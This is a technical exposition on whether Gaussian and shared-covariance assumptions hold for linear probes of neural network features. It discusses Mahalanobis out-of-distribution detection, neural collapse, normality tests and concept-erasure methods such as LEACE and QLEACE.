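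*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) explains that if the vectors differ in length, most projections look like a mixture of normal distributions with the same centre but different spreads. Such a mixture has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If half the points have standard deviation 1 and half have standard deviation 3, the kurtosis is $3 \times 41/25 \approx 4.9$.

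These results concern random directions, whereas a researcher chooses a probe's direction to separate the classes. Diaconis and Freedman also asked how far from normal a projection of Gaussian noise can look. *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (2022) restates their answer. Even the least Gaussian projection approaches a normal distribution if the number of points grows much faster than the number of dimensions, but not if the two grow in proportion. A histogram of a probe's scores, like its accuracy, is therefore informative only if it comes from held-out data.

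### What an LDA probe's AUROC needs

AUROC depends only on the scores. If they are normal within each class, with means $m_1$ and $m_0$ and standard deviations $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$, the earlier formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{\tau_1^2 + \tau_0^2}}\right).$$

The formula holds whatever shape the class has in other directions. For example, it holds for a class made of two distant clumps if the line through their centres is perpendicular to $w$.

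LDA makes this more likely because clumps inflate the covariance. If a class consists of two equal clumps whose centres differ by a vector $\delta$, its covariance is that of a single clump plus $\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. LDA treats the extra spread as noise and shifts its weights so that the score varies less along $\delta$.

LDA's probabilities can be reliable when its scores are normally distributed within each class. Suppose the classes are equally common and the scores have the same variance in both. LDA's scores then have class means of $\pm\Delta^2/2$ and a variance of $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means. The log-ratio of the two score densities at $s$ equals $s$, so each score is the correct log-odds for the inputs that receive it.

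Stronger claims, such as that no curved boundary could do better, require joint Gaussianity. It also matters for QDA and for Mahalanobis distances, which add up squared deviations in every direction, so a slight misfit in each of a thousand directions can produce a large total error.

### Feature lengths in image classifiers

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied using Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-distribution images, here meaning images that belong to none of the network's classes. The method fits a Gaussian to each class's features in the last layer before the class scores, with one covariance shared by all classes. The classes come from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The method rejects an image if it is too far from every class mean. The threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, and the false-positive rate is the share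 of out-of-distribution images that the method also accepts.

The method worked well for some networks and badly for others, and classification accuracy did not explain the difference. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had a false-positive rate of 58.2% on a cleaned set of foreign images. ViT-B16-augreg, a vision transformer trained with a combination of data augmentation and regularisation ("augreg"), was less accurate, at 84.5%, but had a false-positive rate of only 31.3%.

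Müller and Hein suspected that the Gaussian assumptions failed for networks like SwinV2-B, and tested this using the length of the feature vectors. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its squared length has

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\lVert h\rVert^2 = 2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu.$$

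SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If they were independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of a feature vector would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the length would be about 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all points would therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean. The density is highest at the centre, but there is so little volume there that almost no points fall near it.

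Real features are correlated and have unequal variances, which weakens this effect. Müller and Hein therefore drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real features. The lengths of the artificial features varied little, while those of the real features from SwinV2-B varied far more, both within classes and between class averages, and had heavy tails. Feature lengths also varied widely in three other vision transformers with the same architecture as ViT-B16-augreg, but were roughly as expected in ViT-B16-augreg itself.

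The two kinds of variation are evidence against different assumptions. A class's average squared length is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_c + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, whatever the shape of its distribution. Because the simulation used the real class means, any mismatch in average squared length must come from the shared covariance. The heavy tails within classes suggest that the classes are not Gaussian.

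### Quantile plots and variance deviations

Müller and Hein also used quantile–quantile plots, which compare the sorted values of a sample with the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal data give a straight line, and heavy tails bend the line at its ends. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each feature vector, pooled more than a million vectors, and plotted their values along three directions. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The features of ViT-B16-augreg fell close to the straight line.

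These plots do not cleanly separate the two assumptions, because pooling a thousand perfectly Gaussian classes with different variances also produces heavy tails. Testing the shape of a single class would require plotting that class alone.

A separate score measures how much the variances differ. For class $i$, let

$$A = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_i - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

In coordinates where the shared covariance is a ball of radius 1, the class has variance $1 + u^\top A u$ along a direction $u$. The score is the average squared deviation over all directions,

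$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A u)^2\big] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A^2) + (\operatorname{tr}A)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

averaged over the classes. It is 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for ViT-B16-augreg. Taking square roots gives typical deviations from the shared variance of about 51%, 49% and 22%. Sampling error can't explain these numbers. With over a thousand images per class, Gaussian classes with equal covariances would score only about 0.002.

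### How length distorts the distance

For SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors tended to have larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they belonged to an ImageNet class. Müller and Hein confirmed this effect by multiplying the features of images outside the ImageNet classes by a constant. When they doubled the features, the Mahalanobis method rejected all of these images. When they shrank the features to about half their original length, it accepted all of them, and it still did so at the zero vector.

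The last result shows that a point can have a small Mahalanobis distance to a class mean without resembling the members of that class. Genuine images lie in a shell around their class mean, so the squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its own class mean averages 1,024, the number of dimensions. A vector of zeros resembles no photograph, but if some class mean is moderately close to the origin, the zero vector is closer to that mean than many genuine images are.

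This explains why the method often accepts even plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and short feature vectors. With SwinV2-B, it failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, where failing a test means accepting at least 10% of its images.

### Dividing features by their length

The remedy is to divide each feature vector $h$ by its norm $\lVert h\rVert$ before computing the means and covariance. Müller and Hein tried this on 44 ImageNet models and five sets of foreign images. The average false-positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 models improved. For SwinV2-B, the number of failed synthetic tests fell from 10 to zero.

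The table compares six of the models. The false-positive rates are averages over the five sets, and each arrow shows the change after dividing by length.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Variance-deviation score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6% → 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 86.7% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8% → 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0% → 21.0% |
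| ViT-B16-CLIP | 86.2% | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2% → 28.1% |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2% → 38.2% |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7% → 28.3% |

The models in the last two rows have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained network. They differ only in the final stage of training, which used different learning rates and augmentations. The augreg2 version classifies slightly better, but its features fit the Gaussian model much worse. A researcher therefore can't assume that class shapes measured in one network will hold in another with the same architecture.

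The table also shows that a closer Gaussian fit doesn't always come with better detection. ConvNeXtV2-B deviates nearly as much as SwinV2-B but had a far lower false-positive rate to begin with, while augreg2 deviates less and had the highest rate of the six. Dividing by length both improves the Gaussian fit and removes the influence of length, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes to detection.

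Dividing the features by their norms does not make them jointly Gaussian either, because it puts them all on a sphere of radius 1, and a Gaussian with an invertible covariance is not confined to a sphere. The division did improve the fit along single directions and bring the class variances closer together. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, take the success of normalisation as a sign that the distance itself was sound and the raw features were unsuited to it.

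### Detecting outliers is harder than classifying

An outlier detector needs the density of a class to be right far from its centre. A classifier only compares the densities of different classes, so an error that affects them equally cancels out. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, for example, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) fitted Gaussians to three layers of DenseNet, a network that classifies small photographs into ten categories. At the layer furthest from the output, a shared covariance gave a classification accuracy of 89.9%, slightly better than the 88.9% from separate covariances. But at telling the network's usual images from photographs of house numbers, the shared covariance had an AUROC of 51.1%, barely better than guessing, compared with 78.1% for separate ones.

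Outlier detection is therefore a demanding test of the Gaussian model. The results show that the model is often wrong, but an LDA probe on the same features may still classify well.

### Why classes depart from a Gaussian

Besides variation in length, classes can be non-Gaussian because a single label covers several kinds of input. For example, a set of true statements might include both plain and negated ones, which form two clumps if the layer also encodes negation. LDA can still separate the classes when both clumps lie on the same side of the other class. If they lie on opposite sides, the class means may coincide, and LDA then finds no separating direction even though the classes are easy to tell apart.

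A Gaussian mixture, which adds up several Gaussians, can model such clumps. Ahuja and colleagues compared mixtures with one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, on three image networks, three layers and three kinds of foreign or manipulated images. The mixtures' AUROC was higher in 11 of the 27 comparisons, lower in 11 and equal in 5. Either most classes in these networks had no pronounced clumps, or the mixtures had too many parameters to estimate well.

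Training can also give features a shape that isn't Gaussian. In *Symmetries, Safety, and Self-Supervision*, Dillon, Kasieczka and colleagues (2021) trained a network called JetCLR on jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions in a particle accelerator. The training uses no labels. It scales each output vector to length 1, pulls together the vectors of a jet and an altered copy of it, and pushes apart the vectors of different jets. This last goal is best met when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. Dillon and colleagues conclude that LDA's Gaussian assumption fails for these features.

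LDA nevertheless distinguished jets produced by top quarks from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.980 for logistic regression. This is less surprising than it sounds, because an even spread over a high-dimensional sphere has nearly normal projections. On a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the density of a single coordinate $x$ is proportional to

$$(1 - x^2)^{(d-3)/2} \approx e^{-dx^2/2},$$

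which is close to a normal distribution with variance $1/d$. Dillon and colleagues also found that an earlier output of the network, which the training does not force onto the sphere, works better for classification. The sphere may therefore have little to do with LDA's small disadvantage.

A few very large activations can distort the fit more. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of examples but jumps to 100 for the other 1%. Its overall standard deviation is about 10, so the fitted Gaussian is ten times too wide for almost every example. If the classes differ by 2 on this coordinate, its signal-to-noise ratio is 2 for ordinary examples, but LDA uses a ratio of 0.2 and gives the coordinate very little weight. Some outlier detectors clip large activations before computing a score.

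### Neural collapse

There is one place where theory predicts tight, similar classes: the last layer of a classifier after long training. Papyan and colleagues discovered the pattern and called it neural collapse. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, list its four parts:

- The features of each class shrink towards their class mean, so the within-class covariance approaches zero.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
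- The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

The angle follows from symmetry. Let the $C$ centred means be $m_1, \ldots, m_C$, all of length $R$ and with the same angle $\theta$ between any two of them. They sum to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\lVert\sum_c m_c\Big\rVert^2 = CR^2 + C(C-1)R^2\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

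The means of two classes end up on opposite sides of the overall mean, and the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle. With 1,000 classes, the means are almost perpendicular to one another.

Training tends to produce this arrangement because the last step of a classifier is linear and its loss falls as each example moves further towards the correct side. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that, in a simplified model where the optimiser can place the last-layer features anywhere, this arrangement is the only global minimum of the cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large values.

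Neural collapse makes the Gaussian assumption less important, because almost any classifier based on class means will work when the spread within each class is tiny compared with the gaps between classes. The assumption can still be false, since collapse describes only the size of the remaining spread, which could have any shape. The networks Müller and Hein examined were strong classifiers, and the heavy tails appeared in the layer where collapse should occur.

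Collapse is also rarely perfect in practice, according to Kim and Yoon, although many networks show the same tendencies before collapse is complete. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say that collapse often occurs on the training data but not on the test data. The full arrangement of means needs at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 999, but the common ViT-B model has only 768.

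Language models are further still from these conditions. Their vocabularies have many more tokens than their hidden states have dimensions, and the same text can continue in several ways, so their training error can't reach zero. More importantly, a property such as truth is usually not a class the model learned to predict. If the hidden states of all true statements collapsed to a single point, they would no longer contain the city or country that each statement mentions. A middle layer has to keep such details for later layers, so we shouldn't expect its classes to collapse. In the image networks of Ahuja and colleagues, replacing the shared-covariance Gaussian with a more flexible model helped more in layers further from the output, which fits this pattern.

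### Why normality tests reject almost everything

A formal test of normality computes a statistic and asks how likely such an extreme value would be if the data were Gaussian. Mardia's test, a standard choice for many dimensions, uses measures of skewness and kurtosis. Its kurtosis statistic is the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance,

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D(h_i)^4,$$

which should be close to $d(d+2)$ for Gaussian data, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{8d(d+2)/n}$.

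Suppose 100,000 feature vectors with 1,024 dimensions are Gaussian, except that a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.02 multiplies each one's squared distance from the mean. The kurtosis along any direction is then 3.0012 instead of 3. No plot would reveal this difference, and it would hardly affect a probe. But $b$ rises by 0.04%, and its standard error is less than 0.001%, so the test rejects normality by more than 40 standard errors. The test is also poorly calibrated here. The textbook formula assumes a far larger $n$, so even perfectly Gaussian data would give values averaging about 2.3 standard errors below $d(d+2)$.

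Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, decline to use Mardia's test for similar reasons. They study networks that learn new image classes over time, and they represent each old class by a Gaussian. To check the shape of the classes, they reduced the features of ten of them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and overlaid the ellipses of fitted Gaussians. Each class formed roughly one cluster throughout training. This is fair evidence against widely separated clumps within a class, but t-SNE distorts distances and densities, so the plots are little help in judging tails or covariance.

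A class can also have too few examples for some tests of Gaussian shape to work. If it has no more than $d+1$ points and they are in general position, an affine map can turn them into any other such set of the same size. A test whose result doesn't change under affine maps therefore can't distinguish Gaussian data from anything else. Poulis and colleagues' truth probes had roughly 558 statements per class in 4,096 dimensions, so such a test can't show whether those classes are jointly Gaussian.

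It is more useful to ask how large the departures from Gaussian shape are and whether they affect the probe. The AUROC formula requires only that the probe's scores be Gaussian within each class, which can be checked with a separate quantile plot of held-out scores for each class. Plots along random directions are less useful because they tend to look Gaussian even when the features are not. To test the joint shape, one can compare the Mahalanobis distances of held-out examples with those of artificial examples drawn from the fitted Gaussians, after refitting the Gaussians to an artificial sample of the same size.

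Held-out likelihood compares the Gaussian with specific alternatives, such as a mixture. Each model is fitted to part of the data and scored by the average log-density it gives to the rest. If the mixture's average is higher by 1, it makes a typical held-out example $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable. Unlike a normality test, this comparison can favour the Gaussian when a more flexible model overfits. But most of a hidden state's dimensions may have nothing to do with the label, and a model can gain likelihood by describing them better without improving the probe. The probe's cross-entropy loss on held-out labels measures its performance more directly.

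### When means and covariances are enough

Theorists use the term Gaussian universality when replacing each class with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance leaves the error of a linear classifier unchanged. For a fixed direction $w$, the error depends only on how the scores are distributed. If the scores in each class are normal, their mean $w^\top\mu_c$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma_c w$ fully determine their distribution, so the replacement doesn't change the error. For a trained probe, training on the Gaussian data must also produce an equally good direction.

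A Gaussian approximation to the probe's score should work when the score adds up many small contributions and the feature vectors vary little in length. It should fail when a few huge activations dominate the score or the probe's direction runs through separate clumps of data. Diaconis and Freedman's result on chosen directions is another reason for caution, because even if the projections along most directions are normal, the projection along the probe's direction may not be.

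A direct test is to train one linear classifier on real features and another on samples from the fitted Gaussians, then compare them on real held-out data. Of these two, Xu and Krawczyk trained only the second. When the network learned 100 image classes in ten stages, the linear classifier trained on Gaussian samples reached 51.1% accuracy, and a classifier that used the Gaussians directly reached 50.6%. With twenty stages, the accuracies were 40.8% and 41.5%. Both classifiers depend on the same Gaussians, so their similar accuracies don't show how much the Gaussian model reduced accuracy.

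The jet experiment allows a sharper check because Dillon and colleagues also report each probe's false-alarm rate when the threshold passes half of the top-quark jets. For LDA, that rate is one ordinary jet in 133. If the scores were normal with equal variances, LDA's AUROC of 0.977 would imply a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.82, and only about one ordinary jet in 420 would pass. The measured rate is about three times as high. Logistic regression shows the same gap. Its AUROC of 0.980 would imply a rate of about one in 540 under the same assumptions, but the measured rate is one in 181.

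Heavy tails could explain the difference, but so could normal scores with unequal variances. For LDA, the second explanation would suffice if the scores of ordinary jets spread about 1.4 times as widely as those of top-quark jets. In either case, a high AUROC is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate at a strict threshold. For a probe used as an alarm, counting false alarms on held-out data is more reliable than calculating them from the AUROC.

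## Do classes share a covariance, and what does a linear probe miss when they do not?

LDA assumes that classes differ only in their means. If their covariances also differ, a weighted sum of the activations can miss some or all of what separates the classes.

The extreme case is the earlier example of two equally common classes that both have mean 0 on a single coordinate $h$, with variance 1 in class 0 and 9 in class 1. A linear probe can rank points only by $h$ or by $-h$. Both classes are symmetric around 0, so a random point from class 1 is as likely to lie above a random point from class 0 as below it, and the AUROC is 0.5. QDA, with cuts at ±1.57, classifies 88% of class 0 and 60% of class 1 correctly, or about 74% overall. Ranking by $h^2$ gives an AUROC of 0.80.

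The sign of $h$ could also encode an unrelated property. A linear probe for that property would score well, and a researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that the coordinate encodes nothing else.

### Exclusive-or

Covariance differences arise naturally when a label depends on how two features combine. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that a layer stores them in two coordinates with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The label is whether $a$ and $b$ differ, which logicians call their exclusive-or. When they match, the points cluster around $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. When they differ, the points cluster around $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both class means are $(0,0)$, and the covariances are

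$$\Sigma_{\text{match}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{differ}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the sign of the correlation distinguishes the classes, so no linear probe can rank them better than chance. QDA's log-odds in favour of "match" are about $3.6\,h_1h_2$, so it predicts "match" when the two coordinates have the same sign, and it is right about 96% of the time. Each class consists of two clusters and is clearly not Gaussian, but QDA's boundary is still optimal in this example.

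The truth of a statement can have the same structure as Lee and Kondor's agreement experiment. An early layer might encode only whether the city and country are associated and whether the sentence is negated. A statement is true when exactly one of these holds, so truth is their exclusive-or. A linear probe for truth would then score 0.5 on a balanced mixture of plain and negated statements. This fits the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues, which ranked negated statements in reverse. The reversal disappears in the middle layers, which suggests that the model has by then computed something closer to truth and represented it linearly.

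It is therefore not very controversial that language models compute some useful exclusive-ors. Interpretability researchers disagree about a stronger claim, that language models linearly represent the exclusive-or of almost any two features, including pairs whose combination has no obvious use. The evidence for it is that linear probes can recover such combinations from hidden states. The sceptical reply is that nonlinear layers produce them by accident. If $a$ and $b$ are coded as 0 and 1, then

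$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab,$$

so a linear probe that can already read $a$ and $b$ needs only one more ingredient, a unit that is active when both features are present. Among thousands of nonlinear units, some will probably respond roughly like this to any given pair. The probe would then be reading a by-product that the model never uses.

An untrained network is a useful control here, since Alain and Bengio found that even random layers can make labels easier to decode. The strength of the exclusive-or signal matters more than whether it exists. If the direction for $a \oplus b$ were as prominent as the direction for $a$, a probe for $a$ fitted only to data where $b$ is absent could easily pick up both, because $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical on those data. A faint exclusive-or signal would affect the probe much less.

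### When no linear probe beats a constant

Concept erasure edits hidden states so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen property from them. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that this succeeds against linear probes if and only if all classes have the same mean. Success means that the best linear predictor does no better than the best constant predictor under any convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error. The paper calls this property linear guardedness.

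One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss $L$, the average loss over many scores is at least the loss at their average. A linear predictor $\eta(h) = b + Wh$ has an average score of $b + W\mu_c$ in class $c$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\eta(h), c)\mid c\big] \ge L(b + W\mu_c,\, c).$$

If all the means equal $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every input the same score, $b + W\mu$, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor.

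For the other direction, take a logistic probe with two classes and start from its best constant prediction, where $w = 0$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\pi_0\pi_1(\mu_0 - \mu_1).$$

If the means differ, a small step in $w$ towards $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss, so the constant is not optimal. Both arguments hold for classes of any shape, provided their means exist.

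The LEACE method makes the means equal with a single affine map. With two classes and an invertible covariance, its formula reduces to

$$h \mapsto h - \frac{w^\top(h-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \mu_1-\mu_0, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $w$ is the LDA direction. The map slides each hidden state parallel to the difference of means until every hidden state has the same LDA score. Of all the affine maps that equalise the means, this one moves the hidden states the least, measured by mean squared distance.

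LEACE applies the same map to every class, so covariances that differ between classes usually still differ afterwards. In the two examples above, the class means are already equal, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged and QDA works as well as before.

### Equal means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5

The theorem covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to accuracy or AUROC. In the one-dimensional example, a classifier that assigns points above 1.57 to class 1 and all others to class 0 gets 94% of class 0 and 30% of class 1 right. Its accuracy is 62%, even though it uses a single threshold and the class means are equal.

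AUROC can also differ from 0.5 when the classes have equal means but the scores are skewed. Suppose every class 0 example scores 0, while class 1 examples score 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. This can't happen if both classes are Gaussian with the same mean, because a linear probe's scores are then symmetric around the same point in each class.

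He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that training a probe in the usual way will not find such a direction. If the class means are equal on the fitting data, a fully optimised logistic probe gives every input the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. On new data, the means are only approximately equal.

A linear probe can also miss a property because it was fitted to a mixture of groups. He et al. studied networks that turn chest X-rays into vectors. They applied LEACE to these vectors to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the edited vectors still contained information about who had a tube.

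For example, suppose that, along some direction, a chest tube raises the score by 1 and a collapsed lung lowers it by 2, and that collapsed lungs are 50 percentage points more common among patients with a tube. The two effects cancel, so patients with and without a tube have the same mean score. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score 1 higher, and a linear probe fitted only to patients with that diagnosis can detect the tube.

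### Erasing the covariance differences too

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomials. Quadratic predictors can do no better than a constant, under any convex loss, if and only if the classes have equal means and equal covariances. So a quadratic probe can use differences in covariance between classes, and a linear probe can't.

Their method, QLEACE, applies a separate affine map to each class so that all classes have the same mean and covariance. It chooses the common covariance that keeps the edits as small as possible. In the one-dimensional example, the common standard deviation is 2, so QLEACE multiplies the points of class 0 by 2 and those of class 1 by 2/3.

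The choice of map depends on the label, so the edit itself can reveal the label. If the original values were whole numbers, class 0 would contain only even numbers and class 1 only multiples of two thirds. A quadratic probe would fail, but a more flexible classifier could assign even numbers to class 0 and everything else to class 1. It would get all of class 0 and about two thirds of class 1 right, because only every third multiple of two thirds is even. Pixel values carry a similar risk because each map stretches their fixed range differently.

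Quirke and Belrose observed this when they trained image classifiers on edited versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They measured difficulty with an online code like Voita and Titov's, in which a longer code means the categories are harder to learn. On normalised images, the code length for a plain MLP rose from 7.1 without editing to 8.5 after LEACE and 11.4 after QLEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, it rose from 5.1 to 5.2 after LEACE but fell to 1.7 after QLEACE, so the edit meant to remove information made the categories much easier to learn.

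A variant of QLEACE avoids this by applying the same projection to every class. It removes the directions in which the class covariances differ most and leaves the other differences in place. Most networks learned more easily from the resulting images than from images edited with LEACE alone, even though the variant starts by applying LEACE. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods they tested.

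Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, edit the hidden states of language models instead. Their CovMatch step projects out the two leading eigenvectors of the difference between the two class covariances. Their full method, MANCE++, applies LEACE and CovMatch, then repeatedly fits an MLP probe and moves each hidden state to weaken the probe's prediction. It restricts these moves to directions in which similar, unedited hidden states vary.

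They tested the methods on 13 language models and three properties: the gender of the person in a biography, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy. After each edit, they trained a new MLP probe and recorded how far its accuracy exceeded the majority guess, which always picks the most common class. They also measured the damage to a control property, such as the person's profession. The table's limit on this damage is 3 percentage points, and "at chance" means within half a point of the majority guess.

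| Method | Average accuracy above majority guess | Settings at chance | Settings within the damage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 | 39 of 39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 8.9 points | 16 | 38 of 39 |
| LEACE and MANCE | 1.0 point | 25 | 39 of 39 |
| LEACE, CovMatch and MANCE (MANCE++) | 0.0 points | 32 | 37 of 39 |

After the means were equalised, the MLP could still recover a lot of information, and removing just two more directions halved that amount. The information in those directions may not all come from covariance, though, because projecting out a direction removes all the information along it. The table also shows that the MLP-guided moves matter more than CovMatch, since they nearly eliminate the leakage without it.

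With a stricter damage limit of 1 point, the averages were 18.3 for LEACE, 9.6 with CovMatch added and 1.6 for MANCE++. But LEACE stayed within that limit in 38 settings and CovMatch in only 30, so the averages cover different sets of settings. The exclusive-or example suggests why CovMatch can do more damage. The leading eigenvectors of the covariance difference in that example are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which together span the whole plane, so CovMatch would delete both features to hide whether $a$ and $b$ match.

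### How much do class covariances differ?

In image networks, Müller and Hein's variance-deviation scores showed substantial differences between classes. A classifier's linear last step does not imply that the features before it look like Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Some researchers had earlier inferred that it does, because such classes have linear log-odds, but classes of other shapes can have linear log-odds too.

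Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, checked whether classes share a covariance in a small network trained to classify four handwritten digits. The layer before the output had only three units, so its features could be plotted. One digit's features spread mainly along a single axis, and the classes clearly did not share a covariance.

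Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured the differences in two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. They averaged each sentence's final-layer hidden states over its tokens, reduced the result to 50 principal components, and compared classes of 100 sentences each. Their measure is

$$\tilde F = \frac{\lVert\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0\rVert_F}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\Sigma_1\rVert_F+\lVert\Sigma_0\rVert_F\big)},$$

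where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for identical covariances. For two matrices of equal size by this norm, it can't exceed $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, the value for classes that vary along completely different directions. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and recomputed $\tilde F$.

They also fitted a Gaussian to each class and split the divergence between the two Gaussians into a part due to the covariances and a part due to the means. In its symmetric form, the divergence is

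$$\Big[\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_1+\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_0\big)-d\Big] + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\Sigma_1^{-1}\big)\delta,$$

with the covariance part in brackets. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B first and BERT-large second.

| Classes | $\tilde F$ | p-value | Covariance share of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.24 / 1.27 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 | 43% / 40% |
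| Information security and theory of computation | 1.27 / 1.20 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 | 44% / 47% |
| Hateful and other tweets | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.025 / 0.130 | 93–94% |

The first two pairs have very different covariances, so the shared-covariance assumption fails badly for them. But their classes are whole topics, and sentences about computing vary in different ways from lines from Shakespeare. Classes such as true and false statements about the same cities should have more similar covariances, because the statements in both classes vary over the same subject matter.

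The small sample can explain the high covariance share for the tweets, so the share is weak evidence that the models distinguish hate speech by its covariance rather than its mean. When two sets of 100 points are drawn from the same Gaussian in 50 dimensions, chance differences between their estimated covariances account for about 96% of the estimated divergence. The tweets' share of 93–94% is therefore close to what one would get if the classes did not differ at all. The shuffling test is more reliable because the shuffled classes contain the same sampling noise, and it found only a marginal difference in one model and none in the other. Ponde and colleagues also conclude that neither the means nor the covariances carry a reliable signal for hate speech here.

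When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, this is less direct evidence that the linear probe is missing something. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B's activations from before it began to answer maths problems to predict whether the majority vote of its five answers would be correct. At the model's high reasoning setting, an MLP probe had an AUROC of 0.76 and a linear probe 0.64. They suggest that the signal was still present but had become less linearly separable.

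Their other results are less clear. At the low setting, the MLP scored 0.79 and the linear probe 0.78, and at the medium setting the MLP was slightly worse (0.67 against 0.70). On coding problems, the linear probe scored higher at all three settings. When the target was the model's success rate on each problem, the MLP's rank correlation at high reasoning was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. At high reasoning, the model solved 92% of the maths problems, leaving few failures to learn from. Even if the gap of 0.12 is real, it doesn't show that unequal covariances caused it, because an MLP can use many other kinds of structure. A quadratic probe on the same activations would be a better test.

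### When LDA is still the better choice

Unequal covariances do not make LDA a bad linear probe. If both classes are Gaussian, the earlier AUROC formula for unequal variances becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w}}\right),$$

which is largest for $w \propto (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)^{-1}\delta$. This is the LDA direction when both classes count equally in the pooled covariance. LDA therefore still has the highest AUROC of any linear probe, and only a curved boundary can do better.

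How much QDA improves on LDA depends mostly on the class means. We can add a second coordinate to the one-dimensional example. It has variance 1 in both classes, is uncorrelated with the first coordinate, and has class means a distance $\Delta$ apart. LDA uses only the new coordinate, while QDA uses both. The table gives their error rates when the means and covariances are known exactly.

| $\Delta$ | LDA error | QDA error | Difference |
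|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.8% | 24.2 points |
| 2 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 points |
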